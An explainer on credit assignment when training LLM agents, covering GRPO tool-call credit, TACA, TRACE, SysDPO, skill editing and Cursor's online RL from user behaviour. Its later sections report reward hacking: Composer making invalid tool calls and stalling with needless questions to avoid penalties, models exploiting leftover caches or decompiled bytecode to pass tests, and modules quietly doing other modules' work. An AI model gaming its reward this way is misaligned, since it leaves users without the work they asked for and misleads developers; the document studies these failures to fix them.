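Everything outside the brackets is positive, so training pushes against tool calls as a group exactly when failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per step than successful ones. This is true whether or not the calls themselves worked.

The difference need not be large. Suppose the successful refund run has three tool calls and a message, each of the three failures has five tool calls and a message, and every call is 40 tokens long. That makes 30 tool-call tokens per step in the success and about 33 in each failure. Under this variant, the success gets an advantage of +2.12 and each failure gets −0.47. The 120 tool-call tokens in the success contribute about +255, and the 600 across the three failures contribute about −283.

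To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on maths problems with a tool for executing code. Accuracy on test problems peaked at 38.95% after 200 training batches and fell to 26.64% after 500, well below the 35% scored by a reference model without tools. The share of tool calls that executed successfully fell from 69.41% over the first 200 batches to 48.41% over the next 300. The average number of tool calls rose from 1.1 to 2.0 in failed runs but stayed close to 1.1 in successful ones.

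The total credit on tool calls was negative in 404 of the 500 batches (80.8%). Much of this came from the algorithm giving every token in a batch equal weight, which makes a long failed run count for more than a short successful one. In 368 of those 404 batches, the credit would have been positive if every run had counted equally.

The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the experiment found. It is less certain that negative credit caused the decline, since the detailed measurements come from one training run of one small model. One might also expect fewer tool calls if training was discouraging them, but the model kept using tools in about 70% of runs throughout, while the quality of its calls deteriorated.

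The proposed remedy, TACA, has three parts. When the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, it raises all of their advantages by the same amount to bring the average to zero. It also compares the rewards of runs that used a tool with those of runs that answered directly, and adjusts the decision to call a tool accordingly. The third part stores tool calls from successful runs and trains the model to reproduce them. TACA needs no labels beyond the outcome rewards. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points over the GRPO variant. In a test on one model, removing any one of the three parts lowered accuracy by about three points.

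TACA's uniform shift doesn't separate good calls from bad ones. In the refund example the shift is about 0.04, and in a failed run it would raise both the correct lookup and the wrong payment from −0.47 to −0.43.

### Why nobody simply replays the run

A direct way to measure what a step contributed is to go back to the moment before it, try something else, and see how often the run then succeeds. Researchers do something close to this for maths problems by having the model continue many times from the middle of a solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, explains why this is much harder for runs that use tools.

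Credit is hard to divide partly because agent runs are long. A solution to a school maths problem takes 200 to 800 tokens, and a competition problem can take more than 30,000. An agent repairing software typically uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 20 to 100 or more steps, and a single reward has to cover all of them. Zhang at one point estimates that the signal for each action in a 100-step run is roughly a hundred times worse than for a single answer, but later says that no universal rule links noise to length, which seems the safer claim. Researchers have seen agents trained with a single reward for the whole run settle into repeating safe actions.

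The model also doesn't control what the tools return. A payment service may time out, a web page may change overnight, and a customer may answer the same question differently. To replay the refund from its third step, a developer would have to restore the order database, the payment service and the clerk's queue to their state at that step, as well as give the model the same text.

The model also has access to only part of its environment. It receives the result of a query, not the whole database, so a sound decision can look like a mistake afterwards, as with the refusal based on last year's policy. Zhang distinguishes poor decisions from missing information and from sensible exploration that happened to find nothing, and observes that most current methods don't make these distinctions.

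The record of a run may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang gives a small example in which a model takes one of two actions, depending on something the log doesn't record, and every run succeeds. The log is equally consistent with either action being better on average. Finding out which is better requires either restoring the earlier state and trying both actions or making strong assumptions about what the log omits. Most of the methods below do neither, so their step scores are better read as useful guesses than as measurements of cause.

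### Scoring each tool call

A developer can give rewards at the boundaries between tool calls as well as at the end. Zhang describes a 2025 design in which a program checks steps with a definite result, such as a database query, and a model judge rates steps such as planning. For the refund, a program could confirm that the model opened the right customer's order, and the lookup in run 2 would earn its own reward.

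Scoring each step directly requires a checker or a judge for every kind of step. One alternative is to train a critic, a model that predicts from each point in the run how well it will end. AgentPRM trains its critic on the differences between successive predictions, which avoids replaying the tools, and reports needing an eighth as many samples as replaying does. SWEET-RL, from Meta, gives the critic the correct answer and the rest of the run during training, information that the agent never has.

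Reported gains from scoring individual steps are modest but worthwhile. TARL, a method in which a model judge scores each step, improved the pass rate on the customer-service test τ-bench by more than 6% over strong reinforcement-learning baselines. But the quality of step scores depends on the judge's accuracy, and the best step judge in Wan and colleagues' study found fewer than half of the wrong steps.

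Adding up step rewards also causes problems. If three harmless lookups earn 1 each and a wrong payment earns −1, the total is still 2, and a model can raise it by looking up more orders. Zhang covers PURE, a method for reasoning problems. It values each point by the lowest step reward still to come, so the three lookups can't make up for the wrong payment.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

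*CUARewardBench* defined a good step as one that raises the chance of success, but nobody could calculate that chance. TRACE, a method from Tao and colleagues, instead computes how predictable the correct answer has become. It applies to search questions with short answers that the trainer already knows.

At each tool-call boundary, they give the run so far to a frozen copy of the original model. They record $\bar\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that this copy assigns to the correct answer after $k$ steps. The remaining distance is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the credit for the next step is

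$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A search that halves the distance to the answer earns a credit of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. One that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, and one that increases it earns negative credit. The credits for a whole run add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $d_0$ is the starting distance and $d_T$ is the distance after all $T$ tool calls. This total depends only on those two distances, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless searches.

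A search often finds only a link, and the answer becomes predictable once the agent opens the page. Tao and colleagues therefore give each step a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two steps, which loses the exact guarantee against padding. They multiply the result by 0.2 and add it to the GRPO advantage, along with an extra share of the outcome for the last few steps. At those weights, the advantage of an early step with an averaged credit of 0.69 in one of the failed refund runs would rise from −0.58 to about −0.44, so the step would still be penalized, but less than the others.

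The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions about a fixed collection of documents. The smaller model scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO alone, while the larger model scored 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO alone. TRACE also beat GRPO on three tests that used the open web. The amount of step credit strongly affected the results. With the furthest look-ahead they tried, the smaller model scored 28.9%, worse than with no step credit, though this comes from a single training run.

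TRACE can mislead when the correct answer is predictable for the wrong reasons. The customer's message already mentions $240, so the frozen model might assign the right amount a high probability before the agent has checked anything, which would leave little credit for the lookup or the policy search. Tao and colleagues doubt that the method works on long or open-ended tasks, such as a change to several files of code, where many different outputs could be right.

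### Steps that the model itself cites

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit without needing a known answer at each step. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so agents periodically replace their history with a summary. *Self-Credit* has the model cite, in each summary, the numbers of the earlier steps that mattered, and uses those citations to assign credit.

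A model could defeat this by citing every step, so Self-Credit compares the citations with those in other runs of the same task. Two searches match if they retrieve mostly the same documents. In a successful run, a cited step normally gets extra credit. It gets even more if a matching step is cited in at least two successful runs and no failed runs, but it gets no extra credit if a match is also cited in a failed run. In a failed run, a cited step gets a larger penalty if a match is cited in at least two failed runs and no successful runs. The method needs several runs of each task with mixed results, and steps similar enough to match.

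On BrowseComp-Plus, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 47.0% of questions correctly, averaged over three training runs. GRPO reached 33.3%, but without summaries. SUPO is a fairer comparison because it trains with summaries but gives all steps equal credit, and it reached 36.9%. The best rival method, ECHO, reached 41.4%. The test had only 83 questions, so the lead over ECHO is four or five questions. The lead was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 40.6% against 32.1% for the best rival methods.

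Most of the benefit depended on the larger penalties for steps cited only in failed runs. Without them, the bigger model fell to 34.9% and the smaller to 26.5%. The smaller model then searched too much and didn't learn to commit to an answer.

Self-Credit would do little for the correct order lookup. If the model cites the lookup in runs 1, 2 and 3, the lookup loses its extra credit in the success and keeps the full −0.58 in the failures. If the model does not cite it in run 1, the method treats it as something only failed runs do and may penalise it more heavily.

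### Corrections in words

A number can show that a step was bad but not what the model should have done instead. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes a method that provides that information in words. Composer is Cursor's coding model.

In Cursor's example, a model making several hundred tool calls once tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. It receives the error "Tool not found" but still finishes the task, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. To correct it, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point in the text, listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The model then acts as its own teacher: for that step only, training moves its probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint.

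In run 2, a hint placed just before the payment could remind the model to copy the amount from the order. The correction would apply only to the request for $420. The lookup would still receive its −0.58, because Cursor adds the hints to the ordinary outcome reward and doesn't replace it.

The method needs a person or program to find the faulty step and write a useful hint. It can only teach what the model can already do when given the hint, and a wrong hint teaches the wrong behaviour precisely. If the hint contains a fact the model couldn't have known at that point, training rewards it for guessing. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool use, but doesn't separately report how much it helped. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its overall improvement doesn't show that the hints helped.

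Dividing credit more accurately doesn't help when the outcome reward is wrong. Some of Cursor's synthetic tasks start from a working program with one feature deleted, and the model earns the reward if its replacement passes the original tests. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. A method that correctly identified the decisive step in either run would give the most credit to the shortcut.

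## Training several components from one judgement

Dividing credit becomes harder when a workflow contains more than one model. Suppose the shop uses two models to handle refunds. The first summarizes the ticket and the order, and the second decides on the refund from that summary. A customer who complains about the amount has never seen the summary, so the complaint doesn't show which model went wrong.

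Sometimes a workflow produces a poor result even though neither model clearly made a mistake. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user asking for three pictures of a cat getting angrier, with GPT-4 writing the captions and the image generator DALL-E drawing them. In one attempt, the captions described a calm cat, a slightly irritated one and a very angry one. DALL-E followed each caption accurately, but the pictures didn't show a clear progression. In another attempt, the captions went from slightly annoyed to angry to furious, and the pictures did show one. It is much easier to judge which set of pictures is better than to say which model should have acted differently.

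### One preference, several models

The paper's method, SysDPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) from one model to several. It first represents the system as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. The points are pieces of data: the input $x$, the intermediate outputs $y_i$ and the final outputs $z_j$. Each output comes from one model, and arrows lead to it from the data that model reads, called the output's parents, $\mathrm{Pa}$.

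Write $s$ for all the outputs together and $s_k$ for any one of them, intermediate or final. The probability of $s$ is a product with one term per output:

$$p_\theta(s \mid x) = \prod_k p_{\theta_k}\big(s_k \mid \mathrm{Pa}(s_k)\big)$$

For the shop's two models, this is the probability of the summary given the ticket and order, times the probability of the decision given what the second model reads. SysDPO puts the product where DPO has the probability of a single answer, so the loss for one comparison becomes

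$$\ell_{\text{Direct}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(s^w) - h(s^l)\big]\Big), \qquad h(s) = \log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid x)}{p_{\bar\theta}(s \mid x)}$$

Here $s^w$ contains everything the system produced in the preferred attempt, $s^l$ everything it produced in the other, and $\bar\theta$ stands for the reference models. Because the probability is a product, $h(s)$ splits into one part per output:

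$$h(s) = \sum_{k} \log \frac{p_{\theta_k}(s_k|\operatorname{Pa}(s_k))}{p_{\bar\theta_k}(s_k|\operatorname{Pa}(s_k))}$$

Developers normally train connected networks by passing error signals backwards through the connections, which doesn't work when the connection is plain text. SysDPO avoids this problem because each model's parameters appear only in that model's own terms in the loss, so nothing has to pass backwards through the text.

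The loss is still blunt. It makes every model's output in the preferred attempt more probable and every model's output in the other attempt less probable, so a good summary followed by a bad decision loses out. As with credit between steps, some of this evens out over many comparisons. DPO's exact solution, applied to the whole system with a reward that depends only on the final output, gives the first model's ideal behaviour:

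$$p^*(y|x) \propto p_{\bar\theta}(y|x) \sum_z p_{\bar\theta}(z|x,y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,z)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A summary becomes more probable if good decisions tend to follow it. Suppose the first model writes two kinds of summary equally often, and the second model decides correctly 90% of the time after one kind and 50% after the other. If a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, training raises the better kind from 50% to about 62% of summaries. It doesn't rise further because the second model also learns, and now decides correctly 88% of the time after the worse kind.

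Wang and colleagues prove that a system that minimises this loss produces final outputs with probabilities that match people's preferences. The proof assumes unlimited data, training examples that cover every combination of intermediate and final outputs, and reference models that assign every output equal probability. Under that last assumption, the ideal system would write every possible summary equally often, and the summary would not affect the second model's output. Real reference models are far from uniform, so the theorem supports the form of the loss but gives little indication of how a trained system will behave.

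The version above, SysDPO-Direct, needs a record of the intermediate outputs. Most preference datasets contain only inputs and final answers. For these, SysDPO-Sampling estimates the probability of the final answer $z$ by adding up a few likely ways of reaching it, each with its own intermediate outputs $y^\alpha$:

$$p_\theta(z \mid x) \approx \sum_\alpha p_\theta(y^\alpha, z \mid x)$$

Each term on the right is again a product with one factor per output. The exact sum would run over every possible text. The training program picks the samples with a search that penalises near-duplicates, and repeats the search after every update. A company that logs its runs already has the intermediate outputs and could use the Direct version.

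### Two experiments

The first experiment recreated the cat problem with Llama-3-8B writing captions and Stable Diffusion drawing them. The requests covered 40 attributes, such as brightness and coldness. A separate program scored each image for the attribute, and the team computed a preference score from the three results:

$$q = -(a_1 - a_3 + |a_2 - (a_1 + a_3)/2|)$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.6, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 give only 0.4 because the steps are uneven. The team trained with SysDPO-Direct on 6,000 comparisons ranked this way.

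In the second experiment, one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat drafted an answer and another copy refined it. The team trained the pair with SysDPO-Sampling on an existing preference dataset, and GPT-4-turbo judged the answers to 193 test questions.

| What the team trained | Image sequences in the right order | Answers preferred to those of the untrained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | – |
| Nothing, but kept the best of four attempts | 67% | – |
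| Only the first model | 65% | 60.4% |
| Only the second model | 38% | 63.9% |
| Each model separately, with ordinary DPO | – | 57.3% |
| Both models together, with SysDPO | 73% | 66.4% |

Joint training did best in both experiments. Training the image generator alone hardly helped, since it couldn't make up for badly spaced captions. In the answering system, the second model mattered slightly more, probably because it receives the question and writes the final text.

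The image result is the more convincing of the two, although the same scoring program chose the training preferences and measured success, so no person judged the pictures. Choosing the best of four attempts reached 67% without training, but it needs the scoring program and four times the work on every request. In the second experiment, joint training beat training only the second model by about five questions out of 193. The paper also reports 68.5% for what appears to be the same joint setup, so that gap is about as large as the variation between runs. Joint training's lead over separate training is larger. With three models, the trained system beat its untrained version 58% of the time.

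Both systems pass data along a fixed route, unlike an agent that chooses its next tool call based on the last result. Wang and colleagues leave systems with changing routes and feedback loops to future work.

### A component with nothing to train

Many parts of a workflow never change during training. If component $k$ stays the same, it gives every output the same probability as its reference copy, so

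$$\log \frac{p_{\theta_k}(s_k|\operatorname{Pa}(s_k))}{p_{\bar\theta_k}(s_k|\operatorname{Pa}(s_k))} = \log 1 = 0$$

in the preferred attempt and in the other one. The component disappears from the loss, even if it caused the failure. Only the trainable models can reduce the loss, so they receive the entire correction.

Suppose the shop's payment tool drops the cents. A customer returns a kettle that cost $59.90, the model correctly requests $59.90, and the customer receives $59. In 1% of runs the model requests $60 instead, and the customer receives $60. Reviewers comparing the payments prefer $60 to $59 in 73% of cases, which corresponds to a one-point difference in reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model's odds of requesting $60 are about 22,000 times the original odds, so it would request $60 in more than 99% of runs.

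The reviewers' preferences are reasonable and the training works as intended, but the shop now has two faults that partly offset each other. When an engineer repairs the tool, the model keeps requesting $60 and the shop starts overpaying. A developer should therefore repair known tool faults before training on runs that contain them, or leave those runs out.

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) observed something close to this in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, though they used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer instead of SysDPO. One model wrote a search query, a fixed search program fetched a Wikipedia passage, and a second model was supposed to answer a yes-or-no question from the passage. The search program sometimes fetched the wrong passage, so the second model could often do better by relying on what it had learned in earlier training.

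Accuracy rose during training. To test whether the second model still used the passages, the researchers replaced some of them with passages that implied the opposite answer. For example, one altered passage placed Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California, which should change the answer to whether it is in the same state as Mount Tamalpais. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the answer implied by the altered passage 86% of the time. Afterwards it did so 54% of the time, barely above the 50.6% expected of a model that ignored the passages. In the refund workflow, a model trained while the policy search often returns old documents could similarly learn to ignore the search, and continue to ignore it after someone deletes the old documents.

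The same thing can happen when every component is trainable. In Cao and colleagues' second system, a 7-billion-parameter model was supposed to split a question into simpler ones for a much weaker model to answer. During training, the share of these simpler questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. A user who only wants the right answer might not mind, but the developer loses the two intended benefits of splitting the work, which were giving it to cheaper models and checking it step by step.

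The researchers' remedy, Role Anchor, compares each model's predictions under its role instructions with its predictions under a neutral prompt, and penalises changes in that difference during training. The penalty removed 86% of the second system's apparent improvement. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of it came from the stronger model doing the weaker one's job. A penalty can also hold back legitimate learning, though their analysis of the training updates suggests this wasn't the main effect.

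### Finding the component to change

Before changing anything, a developer needs to find out which component failed, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the system to fail. It measures how often a method finds that step and how often it finds the right agent. Finding the agent is easier, since an agent may act many times in a run, and is often enough to decide what to repair.

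Models are poor at finding the step where an agent went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, in which models read the whole record at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the section they were searching. Even leading models rarely found the right step. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent may continue for many steps after a bad decision before anyone sees the consequences.

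A more direct method is to change something and rerun the task. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, which tests a suspected cause by altering an intermediate state and checking whether the failure goes away. *CANTANTE* (2026) varies several agents at once, compares the resulting scores and records, estimates how much credit each agent deserves, and then updates each agent separately.

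Experiments like these can show that a change would help, but not always that it is the right change. In the kettle example, the customer's complaint goes away if either the tool keeps the cents or the model requests $60. To choose between them, the developer needs to know what each component is supposed to do. If the tool is specified to pay the amount requested, an engineer can call it with $59.90 and see that it pays $59. This test takes seconds and doesn't involve the model, so it makes sense to check the tools before blaming the model.

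Some methods give each component its own reward instead of dividing a single score among them. Optimas, for example, trains components with local rewards designed to agree with the result of the whole system, and Li and colleagues report consistent gains from it. A frozen component can't learn from a local reward, but a low reward may draw attention to the component.

### Changes outside the weights

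A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights (parameters). *C-Evolve* (2025) treats each model's weights and prompt separately and optimises only the prompts. Developers can also intervene at several other places in a workflow.

| What the developer changes | Example for refunds | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | "Read the current policy before every payment" | The model has to follow it |
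| A written skill, a procedure the model loads when a task needs it | Steps for an order paid partly with a gift card | The model has to load it and follow it |
| Memory | A note from an earlier run about a confusing return form | The model has to find it and apply it correctly |
| A tool definition | The payment tool requires an order number and an amount in cents | The harness rejects calls that don't fit |
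| A permission | The model can pay only on orders belonging to the customer who wrote | The harness enforces it |

People can read all these changes and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Reversing one lesson in a model's weights is much harder, because training spreads it across many parameters along with everything else the model learned. But the first three changes only work if the model follows them, so a payment limit belongs in the harness.

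### Learning from verdicts and corrections

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn when only its memory changes. It used the banking section of the customer-service test τ-bench, in which the agent must search about 700 policy documents for the rules. The agent, based on Mistral Large, attempted each of 97 tasks four times.

The agent had no memory in one condition. In a second, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In a third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In both memory conditions, the agent then wrote a short rule for what to do in a given situation, which it could look up in later attempts.

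| Feedback after each attempt | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Solved tasks solved again on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | – |
| Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Success or failure, plus a correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |

The agents each solved between five and nine tasks on the first attempt. By the fourth, the agent that received corrections solved 23 and the one that received only verdicts solved 14. Corrections helped most on the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. The agent with corrections solved 22 of these at least once, compared with five for the agent with verdicts. After a failure, a verdict alone let the agent record what to avoid but not what to do instead. With a correction, the harness also listed the differences between the right actions and the agent's own, so the agent didn't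 have to work out where it had gone wrong.

Corrections also raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The team then let each model read the notes in the other's finished memory. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet reached 31.4% with Mistral's. A company that replaces its model could keep the notes, though it would lose whatever it had trained into the old weights.

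The results call for caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system and ran each condition once. The agent met the same tasks again, so the results don't show how well it would handle new kinds of request. Tablan and colleagues point out that the simulated customer varied its replies and that the notes helped a different model, which suggests the agent did more than store answers. The feedback contained no errors. A wrong correction from a tired reviewer could be hard to undo, because the agent had instructions not to contradict or weaken rules based on a correction.

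### Turning reviewers' comments into tests

Company reviewers rarely supply a complete sequence of correct actions and are more likely to leave a note. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for using such notes at the bank BMO, where an agent audits the financial documents in mortgage applications. ESCROW edits the written skills that the agent follows and leaves the model unchanged.

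ESCROW first turns each usable note into a test case, with a description of the failure, a task the agent can run and criteria for a correct result. In one case, the agent had calculated an employee's base pay by multiplying the hourly rate by the hours instead of copying the figure printed on the payslip, so the new test requires the printed figure. ESCROW skips notes that don't contain enough information to establish the right answer.

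Several copies of a language model then read different batches of cases and suggest changes to the skills. ESCROW keeps a skill on the list for editing if at least 40% of the copies propose changing it, and another call to the model combines their suggestions. The agent runs the tests with the rewritten skills before anyone uses them on real applications.

On 210 cases that ESCROW hadn't used for editing, the agent passed 80.0% with ESCROW's final skills. It passed 60.0% with skills that experts had edited by hand and 71.0% with AutoSkill, the best competing method. A case counted as passed if any of three attempts was right, which is generous for an audit that would normally run once. ESCROW's lead over AutoSkill grew from 9.0 to 14.4 points when the researchers counted single attempts. These results come from one bank's private system, and the bank hasn't released the data.

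### Limiting drift without a KL term

In RLHF and DPO, the reference model and $\beta$ limit how far training moves the model, but a text edit has no such limit. Adding a short instruction such as "treat regular customers' requests as approved" to the refund prompt could change thousands of decisions. A developer who can see the model's probabilities could measure the shift on saved runs, much as Role Anchor compares two prompts, but would still have to work out which shifts were harmful.

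Shu and colleagues use regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. They divide cases into categories $c$, such as routine cases and cases where the agent invented a value. In every category, the new skills must satisfy

$$r_c^{\text{new}} \ge (1 - \epsilon)\, r_c^{\text{old}}$$

where $r_c^{\text{new}}$ is their pass rate, $r_c^{\text{old}}$ is the pass rate of the skills at the start of the maintenance run, and $\epsilon$ is 5%. If the old skills passed 85% of routine cases, the new ones must pass at least 80.75%, however much they improve elsewhere. In one run this rule rejected four of nine candidates whose overall results looked good but which had become worse in some category.

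ESCROW also keeps a pool of cases that earlier edits fixed, and tests new edits on a sample of them. The researchers replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback with and without this pool. By the end, the agent with the pool passed 83.8% of all the cases collected, and the agent without it passed 70.0%. Both did about equally well on the newest cases, so protecting old fixes didn't noticeably slow down new ones.

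In a category with 105 test cases and a pass rate of about 85%, an edit could lose four passes and still be accepted. The next maintenance run then measures its allowed 5% drop from the new, lower level. The tests also miss any failure their cases don't cover, and adding cases is expensive because running the agent on them costs between ten and a hundred times as much as the rest of ESCROW's editing process. This expense currently limits each round to a few hundred cases.

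## Using people's behaviour in production as the reward

Contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, and BMO's reviewers wrote notes about their agent's mistakes. Most people who use a workflow do neither, but their behaviour often shows whether it helped them. A programmer keeps or deletes the model's code. A customer who writes again three days after a refund probably hasn't received the money. A clerk who changes $420 to $240 before approving a payment prevents a mistake and shows which amount the model should have requested.

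These signals cost companies almost nothing and come from people who need the work done properly. But the signals are harder to interpret than a ranking, because nobody is trying to assess the model. The customer might be writing about a different order, and the programmer might delete good code because the plan has changed. Cursor has described two systems that train on such signals.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

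Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trained the model on the suggestions that people accepted and rejected.

Bad suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted the model to show nothing when it couldn't tell what the programmer would do next. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

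$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the main change was fewer unwanted suggestions.

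Each training update follows the gradient of the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. The average is over the actions of the model being trained, so each update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Cursor dealt with this by giving users the new version and collecting fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

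GRPO doesn't suit this kind of data because it compares several runs of the same task, and a programmer sees only one suggestion per request. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which tests a similar method, uses a simplified PPO instead, although this makes the updates noisier. The project had too few real users for its experiment, so a language model rated the suggestions in their place.

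### A new version every five hours

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a similar loop for Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer quite well, but simulating the person directing the model is much harder. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor adds that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to raise its reward.

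The editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. The company then updates the model's weights and runs regression tests on the new version. If nothing important has got worse, users receive the new version and the process repeats. Each round takes about five hours.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Naman Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a request and a known solution. Cursor also compares versions on live users, because code can satisfy an automatic grader and still be worse to work with. It looks for several measures to improve together instead of relying on one.

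Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula for Composer's reward, but two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness suggest what the formula might include. Heule and Katz describe both in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes still in the code after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests that the agent did its job, while a pasted error report suggests that it didn't.

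Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, published without the number of users or a margin of error. It's also unclear whether the changes are relative. If they are, and 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, the new figure would be 81.8%. The first two measures probably resemble the reward, so the test is better evidence that training raised the reward than that the code improved.

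### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking in this loop. In the first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a request that the harness couldn't execute. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, but nothing penalised it for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, so Cursor couldn't treat them all as failures.

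A simplified example shows why both hacks increased the reward. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. Users keep 90% of edits on straightforward tasks and 20% on ambiguous or difficult ones. An answer from the user raises the chance that an edit is kept to 90% on an ambiguous task, but doesn't help on a difficult one.

| What the model does | Straightforward task | Ambiguous task | Difficult task |
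|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the edit | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Makes an invalid tool call, which Cursor discards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes an invalid tool call, which counts as a failure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Asks a question, which has no score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a question, and gets the later edit's score minus 0.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Under the original rules, an invalid call or a question is a better choice for the model than an edit whenever the edit will probably fail. Discarding an example has the same effect on the gradient above as giving it a reward of zero, because either way the example contributes nothing. Training therefore never rewards an invalid call directly, but every failed edit makes editing less probable on similar tasks. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the alternatives become more probable.

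Cursor fixed the first hack by including invalid calls as negative examples, as in the third row. An edit is now the better choice even on a difficult task. For the second hack, Jackson and colleagues say only that they changed the reward to stabilise the model's behaviour. The last row shows one change that would work in this example. Asking a question now gets a higher reward than an edit on the ambiguous task, where the answer helps, and an edit gets a slightly higher reward on the other two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends rewarding appropriate questions and penalising excessive ones.

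The example probably understates the second hack, because in it the model would still edit on straightforward tasks. Cursor's real reward had a quirk, which the company doesn't explain, that kept the incentive from ever reversing. Without the fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

Tab also gets a reward of zero when it does nothing. This is intentional, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just carries on typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug has already decided that they want an edit, so a reward of zero for doing nothing lets the model avoid the work without a penalty.

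### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, because the model can exploit every stage at which Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they also think hacks are less likely to succeed with real users. A hack in a simulation simply produces a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and react badly when it doesn't get done. In their view, those reactions mean that each hack alerts Cursor to a bug.

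This is convincing for faults that users notice. If Composer's code crashes, the programmer will probably complain in the next message. But Cursor's cases are weaker support. The company discovered the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and a single user who receives an unnecessary question has little reason to suspect a pattern. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

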